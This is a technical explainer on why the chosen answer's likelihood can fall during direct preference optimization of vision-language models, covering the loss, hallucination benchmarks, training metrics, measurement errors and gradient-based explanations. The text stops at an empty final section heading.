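# Falling likelihood of the chosen answer in vision-language preference training, and reward anchoring as a remedy

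## How direct preference optimization trains a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Developers pretrain it on images with captions, then fine-tune it on example conversations. Many add a last stage, preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between two answers to the same question. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for text-only language models. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) described it as the predominant way of aligning language models with human preferences, but noted that attempts to apply it to models that take images had given inconsistent gains.

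### The probability of an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Many of the experiments start from LLaVA, an open vision-language model. Its vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a small linear layer converts these into the format in which the language model receives words.

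The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write this for text-only models; with an image added it reads

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid m, q, y_{<k})$$

Here $m$ is the image, $q$ the question, $y$ the answer, $y_k$ its $k$-th token, $y_{<k}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. A long answer has a tiny probability even when every token is likely. For a hundred tokens at 0.9 each, it is about 0.00003. Practitioners therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely answer.

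Every factor in the product is conditioned on the image, but the formula does not determine how much the image affects the result. Often the question and the preceding words are enough to predict the next word. A model hallucinates when it states something that the picture does not show, and one source of hallucination is reliance on patterns in text. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) give the example of a system that captioned a photograph "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. To trace such errors, they trained one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For this photograph, the picture model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text model predicted fork, spoon and bowl.

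The fork came from the language prior, which is what the model would say from the text alone. Grounding, by contrast, is the degree to which an answer depends on and agrees with what the image shows. Among the captioning systems that Rohrbach and colleagues compared, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors consistent with the predictions of a text-only model. Those systems were small recurrent networks, so their error rates have little relevance today, but the language prior remains a standard explanation for hallucination in current models.

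### Where preference pairs come from

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) attributes hallucination partly to fine-tuning on example conversations, which teaches by imitation. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's example conversations from captions and object annotations, and some of its statements were wrong. Imitation also trains the model to guess, because whoever writes an example answer does not know what the model can make out in the picture. When Sun and colleagues filtered out 30, 50 or 70 percent of the LLaVA data with an automatic scorer and fine-tuned on the rest, the hallucination scores hardly changed. They suggest this is partly because filtered examples still contain no negative feedback.

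Direct preference optimization trains a vision-language model on preference pairs, each consisting of an image, a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In the pipeline of Rafailov and colleagues, the model writes two answers to each prompt and people mark the better one. Sun and colleagues collected such comparisons for images, telling crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only if the two tied. They paid $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons.

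Other groups replace the human judges with a stronger vision-language model, or let the model under training produce its own preferences. Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs for their experiments from Silkie, a dataset of 80,000 comparisons between answers from 12 vision-language models. Such pairs are off-policy, meaning that another model or a person wrote the answers, whereas both answers in an on-policy pair come from the model under training. That model may be very unlikely to write the chosen answer in an off-policy pair, which matters because direct preference optimization relies on the model's own probabilities.

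### From preferences to a loss

Before DPO, developers usually used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, they first train a separate reward model to score answers as the human judges would. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A number called beta ($\beta$) sets the strength of this penalty.

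Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model by algebra. For any reward $r$, the model that best solves the RLHF problem has a known form. Writing $x$ for the prompt, it is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

so the best model is the reference model with high-reward answers scaled up. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ is far too expensive, but it turns out to be unnecessary. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, makes the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and drops out when one reward is subtracted from the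 other.

What remains of the reward is the implicit reward. Wang and colleagues put the image into it alongside the question:

$$r_\theta(m,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)}$$

An answer that is exactly as likely as before training has an implicit reward of zero. Above zero it has become more likely, below zero less likely. The implicit reward of the chosen answer $y_w$ is the chosen reward, that of the rejected answer $y_l$ is the rejected reward, and the first minus the second is the margin. The DPO loss for one pair is

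$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(m,q,y_w) - r_\theta(m,q,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the first training step the model equals its reference, both rewards are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls towards zero as the margin grows.

Beta now sets how much a change in log-probability changes the reward. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.1, so a reward margin of 3 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 30. A smaller beta therefore lets the model drift further from its reference before the loss flattens out.

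The image $m$ is the same in both terms of the loss. If the chosen answer is recognizably better from the text alone, for example because it is more cautious or better phrased, the model can widen the margin without using the image. Wang and colleagues call this an unconditional preference.

### Two outcomes with the same loss

Each DPO update pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The push weakens as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected answer's. But both pushes act on the same parameters, and their combined effect can lower both log-probabilities. The table shows two possible training results to illustrate what the loss does not constrain. Its last column assumes a beta of 0.1 and a chosen answer of 100 tokens.

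| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Loss | Average change in the probability of each chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | 3 | 0.049 | multiplied by 1.22 |
| −3 | −6 | 3 | 0.049 | multiplied by 0.74 |

With a chosen reward of +2, the chosen answer has become about 500 million times more likely than under the reference model. With −3, it has become about ten trillion times less likely. The factors are this large because they compound over a hundred tokens. The margin, the loss and the weight on the next update (0.047, down from 0.5 at the start) are the same in both cases, so the loss curve alone does not show whether the chosen answer became more or less likely.

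Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. But a training pair covers only two of the many possible answers, and both can lose probability as long as other answers gain it. Razin and colleagues point out that those other answers may be much worse than the chosen one. They use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen answer becomes less likely even though the training loss falls. Wang and colleagues counter it with a reward anchor, an extra loss term that pushes the chosen answer's reward above a fixed value.

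### How researchers score hallucination

A fall in the chosen answer's likelihood does damage if it makes the model's answers worse after training, and most of the evidence on this comes from a small set of benchmarks. They date from 2018 to 2023 and are still in use. *KVSmooth* (2026) reports results on CHAIR, AMBER and Object HalBench, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) reports results on POPE.

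| Measure | What the number is | Better |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench score | Average GPT-4 rating of the answers, from 0 to 6 | Higher |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Share of answers with a false claim about the image | Lower |
| CHAIR, object level (CHAIR_i) | Share of the objects named that are not in the image | Lower |
| CHAIR, answer level (CHAIR_s) | Share of answers that name at least one absent object | Lower |
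| AMBER coverage | Share of the objects in the image that the answer names | Higher |
| POPE accuracy and F1 | Correctness on yes/no questions about objects | Higher |

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench, a benchmark of 96 questions, each with its own image. Some questions contain a false premise, such as asking whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry when the bread has no jam. The judge was a version of GPT-4 that could not take images, so it received a list of the objects in the picture and a human-written answer for comparison. It agreed with human judges 94 percent of the time on the answers of two models. It rated answers with a hallucination from 0 to 2 and answers without one from 3 to 6, so an uninformative answer with no false claim (3) scores higher than a very informative one with a single false claim (2). Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can therefore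 score well.

A model's score can also improve when its hallucination rate does not. When Sun and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with RLHF, its score rose from 1.76 to 2.05 while its hallucination rate went from 0.67 to 0.68. With 96 questions, a rate near one half has a standard error of about five percentage points, so small differences between two models are unreliable.

CHAIR, a metric introduced by Rohrbach and colleagues, compares the objects named in a caption with a list of those in the image. It originally covered 80 object types, and it does not detect a wrong colour or a wrong count. Its object-level rate is the share of named objects that are not in the image, and its answer-level rate is the share of answers that name at least one such object. The answer-level rate rises with length, since every extra object is another chance of an error. Object HalBench applies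 CHAIR to 300 images with eight different prompts. On this benchmark, Wang and colleagues measured an object-level rate of 8.9 percent and an answer-level rate of 43 percent for Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model.

A model can lower both CHAIR figures by saying less. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore also measures coverage, the share of the objects in an image that the model names. The benchmark asks for a description of each of 1,004 images and reports two further measures, the share of descriptions with any absent object (Hal) and the share of named objects that the scene suggests but does not contain (Cog). Lower is better for both. Absent objects made up 4.6 percent of the objects GPT-4V named, against 5.5 percent for Qwen-VL, yet more of GPT-4V's descriptions contained an absent object (30.7 against 23.6 percent). GPT-4V also had higher coverage (67.1 against 49.4 percent).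 Fewer hallucinations together with lower coverage may only mean shorter answers.

CHAIR scores from different benchmarks are not always comparable. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that AMBER computes CHAIR for each answer and then averages, while Object HalBench pools the objects from all answers. If one answer names two objects, one of them absent from the image, and another names eighteen, all present, pooling gives 5 percent and averaging gives 25 percent. In the mDPO results, AMBER's CHAIR also appears under the answer-level label, although AMBER's formula counts objects.

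*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) criticises CHAIR for depending on the wording of the instruction and favouring short captions. It introduces POPE, which consists only of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The full set has 27,000 questions, half about objects that are present and half about absent ones, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common in general, or because they often appear with objects in the picture. This last, adversarial choice tests the language prior most.

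F1 combines precision and recall, and a model that answers "yes" to every POPE question gets an F1 of about 67 despite only 50 percent accuracy. An early LLaVA that said yes 99 percent of the time scored 66.4, so any F1 figure should be reported with the share of "yes" answers. POPE's answer key also contains errors from the underlying image labels, and the ranking of models shifted notably when *RePOPE* (2025) corrected them. Since POPE accepts one-word answers, a good score does not guarantee accurate descriptions. Sun and colleagues found that yes/no results sometimes disagreed with what the same model wrote at length.

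## Measuring whether the chosen answer is becoming less likely

To check whether the chosen answers are becoming less likely, a developer can run the model on preference pairs throughout training and record the probabilities it gives to their answers. Most libraries already compute these numbers. Benchmarks don't measure this change directly because they score what the model writes after training.

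### What counts as likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing the model before and after preference training. It has occurred if the training loss ended lower than it began and

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{fin}}(y_w \mid m, q) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{init}}(y_w \mid m, q)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ and $\pi_{\text{fin}}$ are the initial and the final model. (The image $m$ is an addition here, since the original is for text-only models.) They apply the same comparison to single pairs, so some pairs can suffer displacement while the average rises.

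Standard DPO uses the initial model as the reference model, so subtracting the right-hand side from the left and multiplying by beta gives the average chosen reward. Displacement means this average is below zero at the end of training.

A chosen reward that climbs to +10 and then falls to +2 does not meet the definition, because the chosen answers are still more likely than before training. Some papers use the term more loosely. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a DPO run on the vision-language model InternVL3 in which the chosen reward rose, declined after about step 1,000 and finished near +2. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" to mean that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both answers to zero. Even Razin and colleagues' table of single-token experiments reports the largest drop at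 any point in training, not the drop at the end.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In one experiment, they trained the language model Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most included variants such as the lower-case "yes". In another, they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The log-probability of the chosen answer falls in both cases, so a developer who sees a fall also has to sample answers from the model and read them to tell which kind it is.

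### Why the loss, margin and accuracy still improve

The usual training curves are the loss, the margin and the preference accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the chosen answer has a higher reward than the rejected one. The loss and the accuracy depend only on the margin, so none of the three curves shows whether the chosen answer has become less likely.

Suppose a pair's chosen reward goes from 0 to −1 to −2 during training, while its rejected reward goes from 0 to −3 to −7. The margin grows from 0 to 2 to 5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13 to 0.007, and the pair counts as correct in the accuracy metric, even though the chosen answer has become less likely at each stage.

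Training runs with similar margins can differ in how likely the chosen answer is. Huang and colleagues compared DPO with two modified versions and found final margins of about 27 for all three, although DPO's chosen reward was clearly the lowest. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiplied the rejected reward in the loss by a factor slightly below one. With a factor of 0.99, the chosen answers in the test data were visibly more likely than under DPO, while accuracy and the distribution of margins hardly changed.

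### What to log

| Quantity | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Summed log-probability of the chosen and the rejected answer | The raw measurement, which does not depend on beta |
| Chosen reward and rejected reward | The change in each answer since the start of training |
| Log-ratio per token | The size of the change, adjusted for the length of the answer |
| Share of pairs with a negative chosen reward | How widespread the fall is |
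| All of the above on held-out pairs | Whether the fall extends beyond the training data |

The log-ratio is the implicit reward divided by beta. With a beta of 0.1, a chosen reward of −2 is a log-ratio of −20. If the answer has 100 tokens, that is −0.2 per token, and since $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$, each token is on average about 18 percent less likely. The same reward means something different for other lengths:

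| Length of the chosen answer | Log-ratio per token | Average change in token probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | −1.0 | 63 percent less likely |
| 100 tokens | −0.2 | 18 percent less likely |
| 500 tokens | −0.04 | 4 percent less likely |

Vision-language datasets often mix short factual answers with long descriptions, which can make the average chosen reward hard to interpret. Reporting the per-token average separately for short and long answers helps. However, that average doesn't show whether an answer's log-ratio of −20 comes from small changes to all the tokens or a large drop in one or two, such as the name of an object. Saving the log-ratio of every token for a few dozen pairs distinguishes these cases.

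The average chosen reward can be misleading, so it helps to also track the share of pairs whose chosen reward is negative. If 70 of 100 pairs have a chosen reward of −1 and the other 30 have +4, the average is +0.5, although most chosen answers have become less likely. The average can also be negative when most chosen answers have become more likely. With 90 pairs at +0.5 and 10 at −10, it is −0.55, and the developer should look at those ten pairs before changing the loss.

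### Measuring on held-out pairs

The log-probabilities in a training log come from a different batch of pairs at each step. A batch with long answers has a much lower summed log-probability than one with short answers, so the curve moves even when the model has not changed. A fixed set of held-out pairs removes this problem. It should contain only images absent from the training data, and the developer should score it once before the first update.

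Held-out pairs can also show whether the likelihood falls on prompts outside the training set. Yang and colleagues tested this by training the text-only Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons between answers from different language models, and comparing the log-probabilities of the test answers before and after DPO. Some parts of the distribution rose, but the region of highest likelihood shrank sharply for both chosen and rejected answers, and the average over the test set fell.

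They also reported perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the negative average log-probability per token, so lower values mean more likely text. Perplexity on the chosen test answers was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after training with their own method, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 5 and 22 percent. These figures compare two trained models, so the evidence that likelihood fell from the start of training is the drop in average log-probability.

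There is less published evidence for vision-language models. Wang and colleagues state that the likelihood of the chosen answer often decreases during DPO on images and text, and give this as the reason for their reward anchor. Their figures show benchmark scores, example answers and human ratings, but no curve of likelihood or reward over training. They also write in their introduction that the likelihood falls "despite an increase in the implicit reward". With a fixed reference model, the chosen reward rises and falls with the likelihood of the chosen answer, so they presumably mean that the margin between the chosen and rejected rewards increases. Huang and colleagues plot reward curves for a vision-language model, but the chosen reward ends above zero under both DPO and their own method.

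### What training libraries log by default

TRL is an open library for preference training that also handles vision-language models. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, it logs the loss, the log-probabilities of both answers, both rewards, the margin and the accuracy. Someone who trains with TRL can therefore see the chosen answer's likelihood fall without writing extra code. The documented metrics do not include the log-ratio per token or the share of negative chosen rewards. Evaluation during training and evaluation before the first step are both off by default, so the developer has to switch them on and supply held-out pairs.

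Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* for the training service Tinker lists the loss, accuracy, margin and both rewards as key metrics. Twinkle's *DPOMetric* also records the log-probabilities of both answers under the reference model, which makes errors in the reference easier to find.

The names and scales of these metrics need checking. Hugging Face describes TRL's log-probability metric as the average log-probability of the tokens in the chosen answer, which could mean an average per token. A training log on AlphaNeural with TRL's metric names suggests that it is instead a sum over each answer, averaged over answers. On the validation pairs, the chosen log-probability rose from −1,201.9 to −1,189.2 while the chosen reward rose from 0.81 to 2.08. A per-token average could not be so low, and the log-probability rose ten times as much as the reward, as expected for a sum with a beta of 0.1.

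The same log can be used to check the measurement. Dividing the chosen reward by beta and subtracting the result from the chosen log-probability gives the chosen answer's log-probability under the reference model. This value should stay constant because neither the reference model nor the validation pairs change, and it is −1,210.0 at every evaluation in the log. If it changed, something would be wrong with the measurement.

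In the Tinker guide's sample log, the chosen reward is 0.0536 and the rejected reward 0.0322, a difference of 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021. The logged loss is 0.684, whereas an average margin of 0.0021 would give a loss of at least 0.692, so the margin column appears to be too small by a factor of ten.

Papers also differ in where they put beta. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) defines the implicit reward without beta and multiplies by it later, inside the loss. A chosen reward of −2 in that paper is a log-ratio of −2, but in the notation used here, with a beta of 0.1, it would be a log-ratio of −20. Huang and colleagues include beta in the reward, yet they interpret a reward of 0.1 per token as making each token about 1.1 times as likely. With their beta of 0.1, the correct figure is about 2.7 times.

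### Reading the two rewards together

| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero and rising | Below zero and falling | The result DPO aims for |
| Above zero and rising | Above zero, rising more slowly | Both answers are becoming more likely, perhaps because the model is learning a style or format they share |
| Near zero | Falling | The loss is falling because the rejected answer is becoming less likely |
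| Falling from a peak, still above zero | Falling faster | The model is losing earlier gains, but there is no displacement yet |
| Below zero | Further below zero | Likelihood displacement |
| Below zero | Higher than the chosen reward | The model prefers the wrong answer: check for swapped labels, or for overfitting if this happens only on held-out pairs |
| Near zero | Near zero | The model has barely changed, or beta is very small |

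In the AlphaNeural log, both rewards rose on the validation pairs. The chosen reward went from 0.81 to 3.47 and the rejected reward from 0.48 to 2.14, so the margin grew from 0.34 to 1.33. The rejected answers became more likely in absolute terms, which can happen under DPO as long as the chosen answers gain more.

The chosen reward commonly stays flat while the rejected reward falls. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the margin by making the rejected answer less likely rather than making the chosen answer more likely. This pattern is not displacement, but the chosen reward is still worth monitoring because pushing the rejected answer's likelihood down further can also lower the chosen answer's.

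If the chosen reward has peaked and is falling, the per-token change in the log-ratio helps to judge whether the decline matters. At a beta of 0.1, a drop in reward from +10 to +2 over a 400-token answer lowers the log-ratio by 0.2 per token. The reward could still fall below zero if the run continues, so whether displacement has occurred depends on the reward at the end of training.

When both rewards are near zero, the raw log-probabilities show whether the chosen answer is becoming less likely. With a beta of 0.01, a chosen reward of −0.2 looks negligible, but it corresponds to a log-ratio of −20, the same as in the worked example above.

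### Errors that imitate a fall

Before the first update, both rewards should be zero for every pair, apart from small rounding errors. If they are clearly negative, the two models are receiving different inputs or the software is scoring them differently. Every later reward will carry the same error, which may look like displacement.

Vision-language models resize pictures or cut them into tiles before encoding them. If the trained model receives a smaller picture than the reference model, it will give lower probability to answers that mention fine details. Random cropping causes the same problem when the software draws a new crop for each model. This matters especially for Wang and colleagues' method, whose image-contrast term compares the true image with a cropped copy. Both models must receive the same crop, and the logged chosen reward should come from the true image only.

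**Different prompts.** Each model takes its question in a fixed template with special markers. If the trained model receives the question without them, or with an extra system instruction, all answers may become less likely. Both rewards then start below zero by similar amounts, which resembles displacement, but the shift is present before training begins.

**Truncated answers.** TRL cuts sequences to 1,024 tokens by default and keeps the start. An image can take up hundreds of these tokens, leaving little room for the answer. Suppose the image and question use 900 tokens and the answer has 300. If both models score only the first 124 tokens of the answer, the reward is correct for those tokens but omits the rest. If the reference score covers 124 tokens and the trained model's score covers all 300, the chosen reward is falsely lowered. If each of the 176 extra tokens has a probability of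 0.9, the error is about 1.9 at a beta of 0.1. Hugging Face warns that truncation may also remove image tokens and cause errors, and recommends turning the limit off for vision-language models.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. It usually makes predictions somewhat worse while it is active. If the trained model is scored with dropout and the reference model without it, the chosen answer's likelihood will therefore appear to fall slightly. TRL disables dropout in both models by default.

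Longer answers have lower summed log-probabilities, so comparing sums across different sets of pairs can make the chosen answer's likelihood appear to fall when it hasn't. In the AlphaNeural log, the reference model gives the chosen answers an average of −1,210 and the rejected answers −815, possibly only because the chosen answers are longer.

The chosen reward measures change relative to the reference model, which is not always the original model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) begins with supervised training, then resets the reference model to the result before a second stage. A negative chosen reward in the second stage therefore does not show that the answer is less likely than under the original model. TRL has an optional setting that moves the reference model towards the trained one every 512 steps, which can hide a real fall because each update brings the rewards closer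 to zero. In both cases, the change from the original model can be measured by saving its log-probabilities for the held-out answers and comparing later checkpoints with those.

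## Finding out why the chosen answer's likelihood falls

Several things can lower the chosen answer's likelihood during DPO training, and some of them are harmless. The simplest explanation is that each update has to raise one answer's likelihood and lower another's by changing the same parameters.

### The effect of one update

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability: a list of how fast that log-probability rises as each parameter of the model increases. Let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected answer. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the parameters by

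$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\beta\,s\,(g_w - g_l)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s$ is $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the first step and shrinks as the margin grows. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is the dot product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx \eta\beta s\,\big(|g_w|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx \eta\beta s\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - |g_l|^2\big)$$

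*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) starts its analysis of DPO from the same update. Razin and colleagues use a version that covers any loss depending only on the difference between the two log-probabilities.

The chosen answer becomes less likely when $g_w \cdot g_l > |g_w|^2$. The margin still grows, because its change is proportional to $|g_w - g_l|^2$, which is never negative.

The dot product is the product of the two gradients' lengths and their similarity (the cosine of the angle between them, which is at most 1). So the chosen answer's likelihood can fall only if the rejected answer has the longer gradient. The table shows four cases in which the chosen gradient has length 3, with changes in multiples of $\eta\beta s$.

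| Length of rejected gradient | Similarity | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | −3 | −13 | +10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | +1.5 | −17.5 | +19 |
| 3 | 0.95 | +0.45 | −0.45 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +4.2 | +0.8 | +3.4 |

The model treats the two answers in the third row as almost identical, yet the chosen answer's likelihood still rises slightly. Similarity can lower it only when the rejected answer's gradient is also longer than the chosen answer's. When a pair's own update lowers the likelihood of its chosen answer, it lowers that of the rejected answer by more. So if the chosen answer's likelihood falls while the rejected answer's rises, the cause lies outside the pair.

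A token contributes a larger gradient when the model assigns it a low probability, because the prediction needs more correction. An answer's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so a rejected answer tends to have a larger gradient than the chosen one if it is longer or less likely. When a stronger model wrote the chosen answer and the model being trained wrote the rejected one, the chosen answer is usually less likely, which makes its likelihood less prone to fall.

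This calculation is exact only for very small steps on one pair. Real training averages over a batch, and optimizers such as RMSProp rescale the gradient of each parameter. A developer can still measure the condition directly for a few dozen pairs, which takes two backward passes per pair.

### Captions that differ in one object

Suppose the chosen caption is "A dog sits on the red sofa" and the rejected one is "A cat sits on the red sofa". The model computes token probabilities from scores called logits. Training to raise a token's log-probability raises its logit in proportion to one minus the token's probability.

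The first word, "A", has the same context in both captions, so the upward and downward pushes on its probability cancel. At the second word, the update raises "dog" and lowers "cat". If the model gave them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the log-probability of "dog" rises by 0.5 times the step size.

The remaining words are the same in both captions, but their contexts differ. Suppose the model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.6 in the chosen caption, after "dog", and 0.3 in the rejected caption, after "cat", because the rejected caption fits the picture less well. Training on the chosen caption raises the score of "sofa" by 0.4, and training on the rejected caption lowers it by 0.7. If the model represents the two contexts almost identically, both changes apply to the same score, which falls by 0.3. The log-probability of "sofa" in the chosen caption then falls by about 0.12. Five words like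 this are enough to outweigh the gain on "dog", so the chosen caption becomes less likely.

Whether the update raises or lowers the likelihood of the shared words depends on which context makes them easier to predict. If "sofa" were likelier after "cat", the update would raise its likelihood. The effect also depends on how many words follow the difference. When only the last word of a caption is swapped, no shared words come after it, so there are none to suppress.

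*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a modified loss called DPO-Positive, linked the fall to such pairs. According to Razin and colleagues, it showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one answer into the other, can make the chosen answer less likely. Huang and colleagues extend the argument to images, pointing out that both answers often contain the same correct object names, so a penalty on the rejected answer also suppresses correct words in the chosen one. Some of their rejected answers continue from a truncated opening of the chosen answer. The upward and downward pushes on the likelihood of that shared opening cancel, so any suppression comes from what follows.

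In ordinary datasets, however, edit distance is a poor predictor of which pairs make the chosen answer less likely. When Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by edit distance and trained on each group separately, the chosen answers became more likely in almost every group and only slightly less likely in the rest. Two separately written answers to an open question rarely differ by a single word, so this result is weak evidence about datasets made by swapping objects in captions. But it implies that counting changed words will not find the harmful pairs in a dataset like Silkie, where different models wrote the answers.

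### Where the probability goes in single-token answers

Razin and colleagues tested whether a fall in the chosen answer's likelihood requires long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity. In each run, they trained a model with DPO for 100 steps on one randomly chosen prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They repeated this for ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step. The table gives the average of the largest drop in the chosen token's probability, for models with and without initial supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens.

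| Model | Chosen over rejected | With fine-tuning first | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 |

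In most of the harmful cases, the two tokens meant nearly the same thing. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" after fine-tuning, the probability of other forms of "sure" rose, but so did that of "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

The step-by-step results are less alarming than the summary table. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after 5 steps. By step 25, the tokens with the largest gains were almost all variants of "no", one of which had gained 0.90, so the shift to the opposite meaning was temporary. When the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from a peak of 0.96 to 0.27, but after 100 steps it was still 0.18 higher than before training. Some of these runs therefore don't meet the definition of likelihood displacement.

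Razin and colleagues explain the pattern with the model's last layer. The model condenses everything it has read into a vector, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, its unembedding, and the token's score is the dot product of the two. For one-token answers, they prove that any other token $z$ gains log-probability at a rate that depends on

$$W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$$

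plus a term that is the same for every token. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, and subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, including the negation. What is left may point towards "Yes". In all the models and token pairs they measured, the part of this difference at right angles to the chosen token's vector was larger than the part along it. The proof also covers the chosen token itself: its log-probability falls faster the more closely its vector aligns with the rejected token's.

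### A similarity score for longer answers

For answers with many tokens, the hidden embeddings of the two answers matter as well as the unembeddings. Razin and colleagues turned this into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{y_w,<k},\; \sum_{k'} h_{y_l,<k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{y_w,<k} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{y_w,<k}$ is the hidden embedding that the model produces from the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen answer. The score has the same form as the condition for one update, but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. It is the overlap between the two answers' summed embeddings minus the squared length of the chosen answer's summed embedding. A higher score predicts a larger fall. The full theorem weights each pair of token positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The score sets all these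 coefficients to one because, on average, more than 69 percent were positive in the models and datasets examined.

To test the score, they used it to rank 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B separately on five groups of 512 pairs, taken at points from the lowest scores to the highest. In every model, the size of the fall followed the ranking exactly. The likelihood of the chosen answers fell severely in groups with high scores and rose in groups with low scores. A second dataset, AlpacaFarm, gave similar results.

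Part of this may be due to length. In high-scoring pairs the rejected answer is often longer than the chosen one, because nearly all hidden embeddings point in roughly the same direction and every extra token adds to the overlap. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99 percent of the dot products between embeddings were positive. Razin and colleagues compared their score with edit distance and with the similarity of the last hidden embeddings, but not with answer length. To filter data, they use a version that divides by the number of tokens, which removes the dependence on length. The calculation works the same way in a vision-language model, because the image is part of the prompt, and it needs only one forward pass over the dataset, but they tested it only on text models.

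### When the fall does harm

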